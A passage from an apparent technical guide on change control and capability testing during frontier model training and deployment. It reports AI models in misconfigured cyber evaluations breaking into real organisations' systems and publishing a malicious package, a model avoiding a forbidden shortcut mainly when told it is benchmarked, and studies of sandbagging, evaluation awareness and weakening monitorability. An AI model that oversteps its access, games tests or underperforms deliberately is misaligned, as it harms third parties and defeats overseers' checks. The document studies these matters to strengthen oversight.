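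The removal design has one branch with all ten changes and ten more that each leave one out. It would have identified the cause in the earlier flattery example, where two changes each added 0.2 to a flattering answer's score and the frank answer had led by 0.3. Removing either change leaves only 0.2, so the frank answer wins again. But with three such changes, removing one still leaves 0.4, so the model flatters in every branch and the test doesn't identify any of the three as a cause.

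For routine changes, it is probably most efficient to test the whole package first and investigate individual changes only if something goes wrong. A high-risk change should also have its own branch, because another change in the package could offset a fault in it, and the team might later withdraw that other change. If removing single changes does not solve a problem, the team can remove half of the changes at a time.

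Pairs of changes that affect the same part of training are worth testing directly, even when the full package of changes shows no problems. Examples include a new data mix with a new learning rate, as the experiments with duplicate text showed, and two rewards for different qualities of the same answer. The simplest way to avoid an interaction is still to leave one of the two changes out of the run.

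### A trial for the life-science change

The trial should test only the change in the example request. The team allows a week for the trial, which raises the share needed afterwards from the 5% on the original form to about 5.3%, so the trial should test the higher figure.

Before the week begins, the team trains small models at three sizes, with three seeds for each data mix. If the larger models start to learn hazardous subjects at a lower share of the mix than the smaller ones do, the team can estimate the share at which the full model would start. If none of the models learns anything about those subjects, the team records the result as inconclusive.

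The team then starts six branches from the checkpoint at 12 trillion tokens and trains each on 80 billion tokens:

| Branch | Life-science text | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Two controls | 2%, in two different data orders | Show the result without the change, and how much results vary by chance |
| Two with the full change | 5.3%, in the same two orders | Measure the early effect of the request |
| One narrower version | 5.3%, with no increase in virology or laboratory protocols | Show whether safer text brings the same benefit |
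| One concentrated version | All the additional virology and protocols | Compensate for the short length of the trial |

The concentrated branch addresses the main weakness of a branch run, which is that it includes little of the added text. With life-science text at 5.3% of its data, a branch trains on only about 2.6 billion more life-science tokens than a control. If virology and laboratory protocols make up a tenth of the additional text, or 24 billion tokens, a single branch can include all of them at 30% of its data. This branch is closer to a stress test of what the most worrying text could teach than to a forecast of the finished model, because the main run would spread the same text over 7.3 trillion tokens. The laboratory should restrict access to the resulting model and delete it after the tests.

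The six branches use 480 billion tokens, or 6% of the remaining training. On a second cluster as fast as the main one, they take just under five days, which leaves two days for testing. Every branch keeps the main run's batch size and ends with the same short learning-rate decay, then the same brief instruction training.

Before seeing any results, the team writes down a forecast for each branch, because the earlier forecast of 43% for biology applies to the finished model. The team then measures the loss on each subject, the probability of correct answers to hazardous questions, and performance with and without a relevant paper in the prompt. It also runs general behaviour tests, with some prompts written in the style of papers and laboratory protocols.

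| Result | Decision |
|---|---|
| The full change differs from the controls on hazardous tests by more than the controls differ from each other | Reject the request or run longer branches |
| Only the concentrated branch improves on hazardous tests | Keep virology and protocols at their planned amounts |
| The narrower version improves ordinary biology as much as the full change | Approve only the narrower version |
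| No branch improves on hazardous tests | Approve the change on condition of further tests during the run |

Two controls give only a rough idea of ordinary variation, so a borderline result calls for more branches, at 1% each. The team should expect performance on ordinary biology to improve very little after so few additional tokens. If neither version shows a benefit, the trial may simply have been too short, and the narrower version is then the safer choice.

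Even the best test result leaves most of the change untested. The approval should therefore include a hold point, past which training may not continue without a recorded decision. If the change takes effect at 12.7 trillion tokens and the hold point is at 13.7 trillion, the model will have trained on about 33 billion additional life-science tokens when it reaches the hold point. That is 14% of the total and more than 12 times as many as in the branches with the full change.

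## Changing scaffolds, tools and inference settings

Every capability test measures a model in a particular scaffold, with certain tools and a limit on how long it may work. If the developer later changes any of these, the old results may no longer apply, even though the model's parameters are the same. Change control therefore has to cover the model and its prompts, tools, memory, permissions and thinking budget (the limit on how much reasoning it may write).

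Suppose the developer in the example releases its finished model as a chatbot without tools, after tests show that it recalls few hazardous methods. A year later, the developer lets the model work for hours and adds a tool that searches scientific papers. The models that O'Brien and colleagues trained on filtered text could still use hazardous information from a prompt. A search tool could supply such information, so the new product needs its own biology tests.

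METR has similarly treated access as part of the risk. When it judged OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max to be a low-risk improvement on earlier models, it noted that there were no risk-critical changes to the model's affordances, meaning what its tools and access let it do.

### Three changes to Claude Code

Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three changes that made Claude Code worse in March and April 2026 while the models' parameters stayed the same.

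On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the default effort setting, which controls how long the model thinks, from high to medium. At high effort, the model sometimes thought for so long that the program seemed frozen. Internal tests had shown slightly lower intelligence at medium effort but much shorter waits on most tasks, and Anthropic accepted that tradeoff. A message in the program explained the change, and users could switch back, but most kept the default. After complaints, Anthropic reversed the decision on 7 April.

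The second change, on 26 March, contained a bug. Claude Code normally keeps the model's earlier reasoning in the conversation as a record of why it made each edit. Engineers wanted to clear old reasoning once when a user returned to a session after more than an hour, to make resuming faster and cheaper. The bug cleared it at every turn for the rest of the session, keeping only the latest block. Users noticed forgetfulness, repetition and odd choices of tools.

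The change that introduced the bug passed human and automated code reviews, unit tests, end-to-end tests, automated verification and use by Anthropic's own staff. Two unrelated experiments made the bug hard to reproduce. One of them, a change in how the program displayed reasoning, suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions. Engineers took more than a week to find the cause, and they fixed the bug on 10 April.

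On 16 April, Anthropic added a length limit to the system prompt because its new model, Opus 4.7, tended to be wordy. The limit was 25 words between tool calls and 100 words in a final answer, unless the task needed more detail. Several weeks of internal testing had found no decline. During the investigation, staff removed lines from the prompt to see what each one did, and ran a broader set of tests. One test showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic removed the instruction on 20 April.

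Each change affected different users at different times, so the combined effect looked like a broad, inconsistent decline. Anthropic began investigating in early March but at first could not distinguish the complaints from normal variation in feedback. The first two changes overlapped for 12 days, according to Anthropic's dates. A user who restored high effort then could still have run into the bug and might have concluded that effort was not the problem. Anthropic introduced the length limit six days after fixing the bug, which left little time for complaints to die down.

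Anthropic now runs broad tests on each model for every change to Claude Code's system prompt, and continues to test the effect of individual lines. It has built tools that make prompt changes easier to review and audit, and more of its staff will use the public version of Claude Code. It will gradually release changes that might reduce intelligence, with a waiting period to catch problems. Anthropic is giving its AI code reviewer access to more of the related code. When Anthropic repeated the review of the faulty change with that access, Opus 4.7 found the bug, but Opus 4.6 did not.

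The broader tests would probably have caught the length limit, since they caught it later. They would have helped less with the default effort, because the tests had already shown a loss and the mistake was accepting it.

Outsiders who had kept records could also detect the decline. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* describes an audit by Stella Laurenzo of 6,852 saved session files. She found that the model had shifted from researching first towards editing first. Anthropic's account does not confirm all her claims, but the symptoms closely match the causes the company found.

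### Larger budgets raise measured capability

Users complained because Claude Code had become worse, but they would have had little reason to complain if a new setting had made it better at breaking into computers.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, has measured how much a larger token budget helps with cyber tasks. It published the results in March 2026 in *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a study with Irregular, a company that tests AI models' cyber capabilities. The models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only after the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens per attempt. Success rates rose by roughly the same amount each time the budget doubled, and an attempt at the largest budget cost about $10 on average.

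The token budget also affects AISI's estimates of time horizons, meaning the length of cyber task that a model completes 80% of the time. For the most capable recent models, AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports a horizon of roughly 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours with 50 million. A developer could therefore increase the horizon sevenfold by changing one number in a settings file, which equals about 13 months of progress at AISI's earlier estimate of one doubling every 4.7 months.

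Larger token budgets also improve results on longer tasks. In AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, models attempted a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. Raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59% and required no special skill from the operator. No model completed the whole attack until it had at least 30 million tokens. AISI also cites MirrorCode, a test from the research group Epoch AI in which models rebuild existing programs from scratch. On work that would take an engineer weeks, a recent model used up to a billion tokens to make progress that earlier models could not.

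The gains vary greatly by subject. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues ran six models on five benchmarks outside cybersecurity in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026). They used the same simple scaffold throughout, shortened old context when it grew too long, and let the models submit answers repeatedly.

| Benchmark | Usual token budget | Budget tested | Average gain in points |
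|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The software benchmarks gained little partly because their usual budgets were already large. That does not explain HealthBench, where raising the budget more than 600-fold had almost no effect. AISI thinks extra tokens help most when an agent can check its own work, for example by running code or trying an exploit. On Humanity's Last Exam, letting the model answer repeatedly added 25.2 points when it was told whether each answer was right and 9.3 points when it was not.

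A model usually cannot check a laboratory protocol by running it, so a larger inference budget may help less with biology than with cyberattacks. HealthBench supports this only weakly, because advising patients is very different from planning experiments.

Not every cyber test has found large gains from raising the token limit. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how several governments' AI institutes tested two unnamed models on capture-the-flag tasks, in which a model breaks into a practice system to find a hidden piece of text. Doubling the limit to 5 million tokens made almost no difference, and returns had begun to diminish before 1 million. AISI saw the strongest gains in models released since November 2025, so the results may differ because these two models were older.

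### Scaffolds and tools have less consistent effects

*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) compared three scaffolds on general-assistant tasks such as reading files and searching the web. One was a simple loop of reasoning and action, and the other two planned the work first. For Claude Opus 4.7, the gap between the best and worst scaffolds on the harder tasks was 28 percentage points, or 14 if attempts that failed because of a software defect counted as wrong. For GPT-5.5, the gap was 6 points. The simple loop also had a different set of tools, so the scaffold's structure may not explain the whole gap. The results did not support Starace's prediction that stronger models would depend less on the scaffold.

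Other comparisons found smaller differences in success rates. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Golev, 2026) tested two models in three coding scaffolds on 50 tasks. For each model, success rates differed by at most 8 percentage points between scaffolds, but tokens per solved task differed by a factor of up to 40. METR (2026) tested whether elaborate commercial scaffolds beat its own simpler ones. With Opus 4.5, Claude Code did no better than METR's basic loop, and with GPT-5, OpenAI's Codex did no better than METR's other scaffold. Giving Claude Code four times as many tokens barely changed its result.

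Switching between two good scaffolds may therefore matter little, while a weak or badly matched one can make a model look much less capable than it is. The comparisons cover too few tasks to predict which will happen with a new model. An efficient scaffold also has an advantage under a fixed token budget because it leaves more tokens for further attempts.

Removing a tool may not remove the ability it provides. Seah and colleagues removed either the tool for running Python or the one for running Bash, a command language, but left both languages installed. The models used the remaining tool to run the other language. Their success rates fell somewhat, and on one set of tasks losing the Python tool increased token use by 13 times for one model and 120 times for the other. A developer that wants to stop a model from running code has to block code execution in the operating system.

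### Test environments are configuration too

An error in a test environment can do harm before a model is released. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes capture-the-flag tests in an environment from Irregular. According to the prompts, the models had no internet access, but the machines were connected because of a misunderstanding between the two companies, and neither company knew.

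In one test, the fictional target shared its name with a real company's website. In four attempts at that test, the model broke into the real company's systems and reached a database containing several hundred rows of production data. In another test, a model published a malicious package on PyPI, the public library of Python software, and 15 real systems ran it within about an hour. A third model broke into another organisation's web application. None of the organisations Anthropic had reached had noticed the intrusions.

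Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) adds a fourth incident, from January, which an initial search of about 141,000 transcripts had missed. The fault had gone unnoticed for about six months. Anthropic also criticises the models' conduct, but believes that none of the incidents would have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended.

The prompt contained the declared configuration, but the effective configuration had an open connection, so reading the prompt could not reveal the error. A program inside the test environment could have detected it by trying to reach an outside address before each test. Staff can verify that such a check works by occasionally opening a connection to a harmless server they control and seeing whether the program stops the test.

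Anthropic suspended its cyber tests and has since resumed them with new rules. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) asks outside testers to verify isolation before every evaluation, monitor the model in real time and confirm that each task can be solved. Prompts should state limits as instructions ("do not access the internet") rather than as facts, which may be wrong. Anthropic also found other misconfigurations in its own test environments, none of which had led to a break-in elsewhere.

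A wrong setting can also distort the score. A model with internet access might look up a solution and appear more capable than it would be offline. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) found that the computing resources available to a test could change a coding score by more than the few percentage points that often separate leading models.

### A procedure for changing the arrangement

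The developer first gives the whole arrangement one version number, so that a change to any part creates a new version. This table extends the three-level scheme for training changes to the parts of an arrangement:

| Part | What to record | Changes that need capability tests first |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | The full text that each model receives | Expert guidance on a hazardous subject |
| Tools | Versions, and what each tool can reach | Scientific search, code execution, laboratory equipment |
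| Memory | What the program keeps, shortens and deletes | Memory that lasts across sessions |
| Permissions | Files, accounts, network access, actions that need human approval | Internet access, or fewer approvals |
| Inference settings | Effort, token and time limits, number of attempts | Any value above the tested maximum |
| Safeguards | Versions of filters and monitors | Removal or weakening |

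The record should include samples of what the program sends to the model. In Claude Code's case, comparing requests from before and after an idle hour would have shown the reasoning disappearing at every turn. Software could also check automatically that the current turn's reasoning is still present.

Next, the team tests each change by itself and then all of them together. For four changes, this takes six configurations, including the old one. With 71 cyber tasks, five attempts at each and AISI's average of $10 per attempt, one configuration costs about $3,550 to test and all six cost about $21,300. This is affordable for a major release, but a team that edits its prompts every day would need a cheaper set of tests for those edits.

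The tests should use the largest budget that any user will have. AISI also compares models at a low limit of 2.5 million tokens, which it acknowledges understates what they can do. A developer needs results at both budgets, using the low one to compare versions and the largest to judge the danger.

If the score is still rising at the largest budget tested, it is only a lower bound. Suppose a model solves 40% of tasks with 12.5 million tokens, 46% with 25 million and 52% with 50 million. If the trend continued, it would solve 70% with 400 million. Repeated attempts also raise the success rate. A model that succeeds 5% of the time has a 64% chance of at least one success in 20 independent attempts, so a limit on each attempt is of little use if the number of attempts is unlimited.

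The developer then releases the new version to a small group of users and monitors it for a set period, such as two weeks, without changing anything else for that group. The trial has to include the conditions that could expose a problem. For example, the Claude Code bug appeared only in sessions that had been idle for an hour, which testers could have created deliberately. Monitoring should also track attempts at misuse and whether they succeed, since users mostly complain when something gets worse.

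Anthropic's new waiting periods apply to changes that might reduce intelligence, but changes that might increase a dangerous capability need them at least as much. A two-week wait for every change would allow only 26 changes a year for each group of users, so the developer should reserve the full period for changes in the table's last column and any others whose effects are hard to measure.

### Scaffolds built by customers

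Many customers connect a model to their own software, and the developer never sees their prompts or tools before they are in use. The developer therefore has to test what a capable customer could build. One approach is to run several strong scaffolds with generous budgets and base the safety decision on the highest score. The developer should repeat the tests after release, because someone may invent a better scaffold even if the model has not changed.

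A developer that runs the model on its own servers can still limit tokens and requests and filter inputs and outputs, whatever scaffold the customer uses. Anthropic reports that the cyber filters on one of its released models, Claude Fable 5, would have blocked the three incidents it studied in depth. Anthropic ran this test itself after the incidents, but the result supports placing such controls on the server. A customer can get around a limit on one conversation by starting another, so the developer should also count usage by account.

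A developer can impose conditions by contract on a small number of partners. Anthropic does this with organisations that run cyber tests in their own scaffolds on models with reduced safeguards. It does not apply these conditions to customers of models with full safeguards, and inspecting every customer's software would be impractical.

Customers need change control as well. One user quoted by InfoQ objected that Anthropic had altered the system prompt without telling people, and another said that a decline in an automated process may go unnoticed for several tasks. None of the three Claude Code changes affected customers who called the models directly, but customers who used Anthropic's software kit for building agents were affected. A developer can help by announcing changes and letting customers stay on a tested version for a fixed time, unless that version has a serious safety fault.

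None of the server controls work once a developer publishes a model's parameters. Users can then remove the filters, add any tool and use as many tokens as they can pay for. The developer cannot withdraw the model either, so pre-release tests have to allow for larger token budgets and better scaffolds than anyone uses at the time.

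## Detecting a shift in dangerous capabilities at checkpoints

To detect a gain in a dangerous capability, the developer has to test the model repeatedly while it trains. Such a gain produces no errors, unlike a bad release of a web service, which the operator can stop when the error rate rises.

One practical arrangement is to run a small set of quick tests at regular checkpoints and a fuller set at hold points. In the example run, the change takes effect at 12.7 trillion tokens, and the approval sets the first hold point at 13.7 trillion. The team could run the quick tests every 0.5 trillion tokens, or every five days, and add hold points at 15.7 trillion, 17.7 trillion and the end of the run. This schedule has 15 rounds of quick tests and four rounds of fuller tests.

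### Choosing the tests

| Subject | Quick tests at checkpoints | Fuller tests at hold points |
|---|---|---|
| Biology | Unpublished questions on hazardous subjects; spotting errors in laboratory protocols | Experts grade long answers and plans; an uplift trial if the results are unclear |
| Cybersecurity | Finding a known flaw in a short program | Attacks on an isolated practice network with a large token budget |
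| AI research | Short coding tasks that a program can score | Research tasks that take skilled people a day or more |

A quick test has to run without human graders, and it should be neither too easy nor too hard for the current model. Its scores also have to predict scores on the fuller test. The team can check this before the run by giving both tests to several older models. If the models that do best on the fuller test do not also do well on the quick one, the quick test is measuring something else.

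The team compares each checkpoint with the previous one to find sudden jumps and with the forecast to find gradual drift. The first comparison alone would miss slow growth. If a score rises by one point more than expected at each of ten checkpoints, no single step looks alarming, but it ends up ten points above the forecast.

A control subject, such as history, helps interpret the result. If the biology score is four points above its forecast and the history score is too, the model has probably improved in general. If only the biology score is above its forecast, the additional life-science text is a more likely cause.

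Fuller tests measure the danger more directly, but they usually involve few people. In one of Anthropic's biology exercises for Claude Mythos 5.2, 13 of 16 participants said they could not have finished the task in 16 hours without the model. With a group this small, the true share could be anywhere from about 54% to 96%. Graders estimated that reproducing the submissions without the model would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for submissions made with Claude Opus 5.5. However, no submission scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility.

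The blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes these results and agrees that they did not call for Anthropic's next biology threshold, but objects that Anthropic did not make clear what result would call for it. A team can avoid this problem by writing down, before a hold point, which results would prevent training from continuing.

### How many questions a test needs

Suppose a model answers 10% of hazardous questions correctly, and the team wants to detect a rise to 15%. A common standard is a 5% chance of a false alarm when nothing has changed and an 80% chance of detecting the rise when it is real (80% power). The number of questions needed at each checkpoint is approximately

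*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the old and new rates. Here this is 7.84 × 0.2175 / 0.0025, or about 680 questions. Detecting a rise to only 12% would take about 3,800.

The formula assumes that the questions are independent, but five questions about the same experiment are correlated, because a model that understands the experiment will tend to get all five right. If the correlation within each group of five is 0.3, the team needs 1 + 4 × 0.3 = 2.2 times as many questions, or about 1,500.

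Using the same questions at both checkpoints reduces the number needed, because differences in difficulty cancel out. The number then depends on how many answers change. If 7% of the answers go from wrong to right and 2% from right to wrong, the score still rises by five points, but the team needs only 7.84 × (0.07 + 0.02 − 0.05²) / 0.05², or about 275 questions. Using the same questions helps less when many answers change at random.

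For slow or expensive tasks, the team can use a sequential test, which lets it stop as soon as the evidence is strong enough. To compare a known success rate of 10% with a possible 15%, the team keeps a running total. Each success adds ln(0.15/0.10), or 0.405, and each failure subtracts ln(0.90/0.85), or 0.057. The team concludes that the rate has risen if the total reaches 2.77, and that it has not if the total falls to −1.56. On average this takes about 125 tasks if the rate is still 10% and 155 if it is 15%. A one-sided test of fixed size would need about 250 tasks for the same error rates. Running an ordinary test after every task and stopping at the first significant result would cause far more false alarms.

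### False alarms and alarm limits

If each test has a 5% false-alarm rate, the chance of at least one false alarm across 20 independent tests is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. The example run has three subjects and 15 rounds of quick tests, which makes 45 comparisons and raises the chance to 90%. A team that keeps getting false alarms will soon start to ignore alarms.

The simplest correction divides the 5% by the number of tests. With 20 tests, each would have to meet a 0.25% level, and detecting the rise from 10% to 15% would take about 1,300 questions instead of 680. Using two limits requires less testing. Crossing the lower limit leads to a second quick test, and crossing the higher one brings forward the fuller tests.

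For the quick biology test, the team could prepare 5,000 questions and have the model answer all of them just before the change. At each later checkpoint, the model answers a random 1,000 of them, and the team compares these answers with the earlier ones. If 10% of the answers switch between right and wrong, the standard error of the change in score is the square root of 0.10/1,000, or one percentage point. The limits below are two and three points above the forecast, which rises from 40% to 43% over the rest of the run.

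| Tokens completed | Additional life-science tokens | Forecast | Repeat the test above | Bring forward fuller tests above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13.7 trillion | 33 billion | 40.4% | 42.4% | 43.4% |
| 15.7 trillion | 99 billion | 41.2% | 43.2% | 44.2% |
| 17.7 trillion | 164 billion | 42.1% | 44.1% | 45.1% |
| 20 trillion | 240 billion | 43% | 45% | 46% |

If the other two subjects have similar limits and the forecasts are right, a score should cross a lower limit by chance about once in the whole run. The probability that any score crosses a higher limit by chance during the run is about 6%. At any one checkpoint, a real excess of five points would cross the higher limit 98% of the time, but an excess of three points would cross it only half the time.

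These limits need adjusting to the actual run. If 20% of the answers change instead of 10%, the standard error rises to 1.4 points. The forecast is also unlikely to follow a straight line, because scores often improve faster when the learning rate falls near the end of training.

To detect a small but lasting excess, the team can keep a cumulative sum. At each checkpoint, it adds the number of points above the forecast, subtracts 0.5, and resets the total to zero if it is negative. Excesses of 1.8, 1.2, 1.6, 1.9 and 1.4 points would all stay under the lower limit, but the total would reach 5.4 at the fifth checkpoint. If the alarm is set at 5, the chance of a false alarm in any of the three subjects during the run is about 5%.

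### Why a normal score can be wrong

The arithmetic covers only random variation. Even a test with 10,000 questions can give the wrong result if it does not bring out what the model can do.

An unfinished model cannot yet follow instructions, so if the prompt asks for a protocol, it may write another request instead of an answer. Quick tests can avoid some of this problem by showing the model several solved questions before the real one and measuring the probability it gives to the correct answer. At hold points, the team can prepare a copy of the model in the same way as the trial branches. The team has to prepare the copy the same way every time, because a better method would raise the score even if the model had not changed.

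Outside evaluators often have limited access, information and time, and Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) warn in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that these limits can cause them to miss dangerous capabilities. If evaluators can use only the public product, its safeguards may hide the model's full ability, and limits on requests may keep them from collecting enough results. The paper describes three levels of access. At the lowest, evaluators see little more than the model's outputs, and at the highest they can examine its internal activity and fine-tune it.

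Leaked questions can also distort a score, usually by raising it, though Marin's leaked mathematics questions lowered the model's score in the usual format. The best check is a set of new questions that the team has never published or sent to an outside model. If the score rises by ten points on old questions but only two on new ones of similar difficulty, the model has probably memorised some of the old ones. In the example, the new text may include the papers that the questions came from. The model would then have gained real knowledge, and the rise would rightly remain after the team filtered out copies of the questions.

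A test near its maximum score cannot show much improvement. techUK's *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report* reports that models' knowledge of chemistry and biology is already well beyond PhD level. A model that scores 96% on a quiz might gain only two points even if its practical ability has doubled. The team should replace such a test before the run, or at least give the old and new versions to the same checkpoint so that it can link the two series of scores.

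A model might also underperform deliberately, which researchers call sandbagging. One possible sign is a score below chance. On 1,000 questions with four options each, guessing gives about 250 correct answers, with a standard deviation of 14. Unless the scoring program is faulty, a model that gets only 200 right almost certainly recognises many correct answers and avoids them. This check wouldn't detect a model that sandbagged more carefully, because it would choose a believable score.

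Brief fine-tuning can help reveal skills that a model is hiding. In 2024 Ryan Greenblatt and colleagues trained models to hide a skill unless the prompt contained a password, and found that fine-tuning on a few good demonstrations was often enough to bring the skill back. Those models had learned to hide the skill through ordinary training, so a model that hides one strategically might be harder to expose. Such sandbagging is probably less of a concern during pretraining, when the model has been trained only to predict text and not to act as an agent. The loss on hazardous text is a useful second measurement at that stage, because pretraining directly trains the model to lower it.

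### Models that suspect a test

Finished models increasingly recognise tests. The UK AI Security Institute reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties that make models easy to monitor are weakening. The technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), adds that some are weakening faster than the institute expected. In 96% of runs of one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) on the Chinese news site 凤凰网.

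A model can suspect that it is being tested without acting on the suspicion. Anthropic tried to measure the difference by having an investigator with interpretability tools look for signs of test awareness inside the model. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of Mythos 5.2's audit transcripts showed internal awareness connected to a concrete choice, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5. Cheema criticises Anthropic for giving little indication of how much the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

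In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) took a task on which Claude Fable 5.2 often used a forbidden shortcut and added one line saying the task was part of a benchmark that measures agent behaviour. The share of attempts with a shortcut fell from 34% to 7% for Fable 5.2, but only from 57% to 53% for Fable 5.1. This was a few days' work on one environment, and peralice calls it very tentative.

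Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared six models in safety tests and in similar situations during real use. All six did worse in the tests, whereas models that behave well only when watched would be expected to do better in them. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it the test's objective moved the results substantially, in opposite directions depending on whether the stated objective was correct. These findings may be consistent with peralice's experiment, since peralice's line also hinted at what the benchmark measured.

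Both experiments concern behaviour, not capability, so they do not show that models hide dangerous skills. They do suggest that the team could add a check to the fuller tests by presenting the same biology problem as an exam question, as a request from a student and as part of a longer research task, then comparing the scores. A large gap would show that the result depends on how the model interprets the situation. A small gap is less informative, because the model may recognise all three as tests.

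Charnock and colleagues point out that reading a model's reasoning can help distinguish a refusal or deliberate failure from a real limit on its capabilities. This check is becoming less reliable. In AISI's tests, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing out any working. The limit for earlier models was about six minutes.

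A model's awareness of being tested can also make an entire test inconclusive. According to the Claude Opus 4.6 system card, quoted in *Igor Ivanov's Shortform*, Apollo Research received one checkpoint on 24 January and another on 26 January, but the model was so aware of being tested that Apollo could not properly evaluate its alignment. At a hold point, such a result should count as a missing test, not a passed one.

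### Comparing a model's internal activity

Because test scores can mislead, researchers have also tried to compare the internal workings of models. When a model processes text, each layer produces a long list of numbers called activations. The team can give the same documents to checkpoints from before and after a change and look for activation patterns that have become stronger. As with test scores, the comparison is much more informative with a control branch.

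Results from 2025 were encouraging for detecting narrow changes. OpenAI researchers compared GPT-4o's activations before and after fine-tuning it on bad answers, and found a pattern that strongly influenced whether the model became misaligned more generally. Julian Minder and colleagues found that narrow fine-tuning leaves traces in a model's activations, even on unrelated text, that can reveal what the model was trained on. But mixing ordinary text into the training data made the traces much weaker. In the example run, about 95% of the text is still unrelated to life science, so the trace could be faint.

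In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025), Nanda cites Anthropic's study of test awareness in Claude Sonnet as a case where a simple method worked better than a more complicated one. The simple method was activation steering, which adds a pattern to the model's activations or removes it. A team could use steering to weaken the pattern for test awareness and then repeat a capability test. A higher score would be a reason to suspect sandbagging, but an unchanged score might only mean that the team had found the wrong pattern.

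Newer tools translate activations into words. Anthropic has trained Claude to describe its internal activity in readable text. In October 2026, Ayonrinde and Lindsey presented an improved "lens" in *Circuits Updates*, which reads out the concepts a model represents in its middle layers. The older version averaged over many positions in a text, including some that added mostly noise. The new one groups similar activations and largely ignores the groups that give poor readings. In the researchers' tests, it found the intermediate steps of the model's reasoning more reliably, but they describe the work as preliminary.

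In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) explains that Anthropic's interpretability team has moved away from trying to explain models completely and towards safety work that could produce benefits within 18 months. Anthropic already uses tools that translate activations into text in some of its monitoring, but the team does not consider them reliable enough to be the main safeguard.

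Internal comparisons are also highly prone to false alarms. If the team tests 100,000 patterns at a 0.1% significance level, it should expect about 100 apparent differences by chance. Even a real difference would not show that the model can do anything dangerous, since a stronger response to virology papers could mean only that the model recognises them more easily. Finding no difference would not rule out a dangerous capability either. Nanda (2025), in *Interpretability will not reliably find deceptive AI*, notes that these methods make errors, have no ground truth to compare against and cannot easily prove that something is absent.

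For now, the comparison is most useful for deciding what to test next. If the branch with the new mix responds much more strongly than the control to text about one laboratory method, the team can write more questions about that method. The team should not cancel a fuller test because the comparison shows no notable difference.

### Frequent cheap tests or rare thorough ones

The quick tests use almost no compute. At 3,000 questions per round and 1,000 tokens per question, all 15 rounds use 45 million tokens, while the run trains on 100 billion a day. With tests only at hold points, a sudden rise could go unnoticed for up to 20 days. The quick tests reduce that to up to five.

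Running a test more often does not make up for skills it fails to cover, however. Suppose a quick test has a 50% chance of catching a dangerous change. If its misses are random, the four rounds between two hold points will catch 94% of such changes. If it misses half of them because it has no questions on the relevant skill, four rounds will still catch only 50%. Sandbagging and test awareness can also cause the same misses in every round.

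Some thorough tests are dangerous to run. AISI paused its highest-risk cyber tests after agents in one evaluation took sustained action against real people. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes how AISI tightened internet access, added real-time monitoring and reviewed the design of its tests before resuming most of them at least about a month later. A developer that relied on one such test could find it unavailable when the run reached a hold point.

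Outside evaluators also often have little time. Charnock and colleagues found that evaluators' access before release ranges from none to more than 20 working days, and that Apollo Research and AISI each had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. In less than a week, an evaluator can run existing tests but has little time to develop new ones or investigate a strange result.

The two kinds of test therefore work best together. Developers can use quick test results to run the fuller tests earlier, but never to skip them. Anthropic used a similar arrangement to search 481 million transcripts for unintended internet access. A cheap scan selected 9.2 million, about 2%, which Claude then reviewed. This works for a capability only if the quick tests are sensitive to it, so the hold points have to stay in place even after 15 quick tests with normal results.

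If each round of fuller tests takes three days and the team pauses training for all four, the computers stand idle for 12 days. At later hold points, the team can avoid most of this idle time by starting the fuller tests on a checkpoint saved three days earlier and running only the quick tests at the hold point. At the first hold point, the team should wait for the fuller tests. The main purpose of this hold point is to find out what the additional life-science tokens do, and a checkpoint from three days earlier would have trained on only about 23 billion of them instead of 33 billion.

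## Stopping, rolling back and repairing a run

Suppose the model scores five points above forecast on the quick biology test at 14.7 trillion tokens, 2 trillion after the example change took effect. Someone has to decide within hours whether to continue training, and within days what to do about the training already done.

### Who may stop a run

The testers who had doubts about the April 2025 update to GPT-4o could advise against it but apparently could not delay it. People who approve a change are also badly placed to stop it later, because stopping it suggests they were wrong to approve it.

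Stopping a run by mistake usually wastes less time than continuing one by mistake. In the example run, the team loses one day if it halts for a day over a false alarm, but 20 if a real fault goes unnoticed for another 20 days. It would therefore break even with 20 one-day false alarms for every real fault that it caught 20 days sooner.

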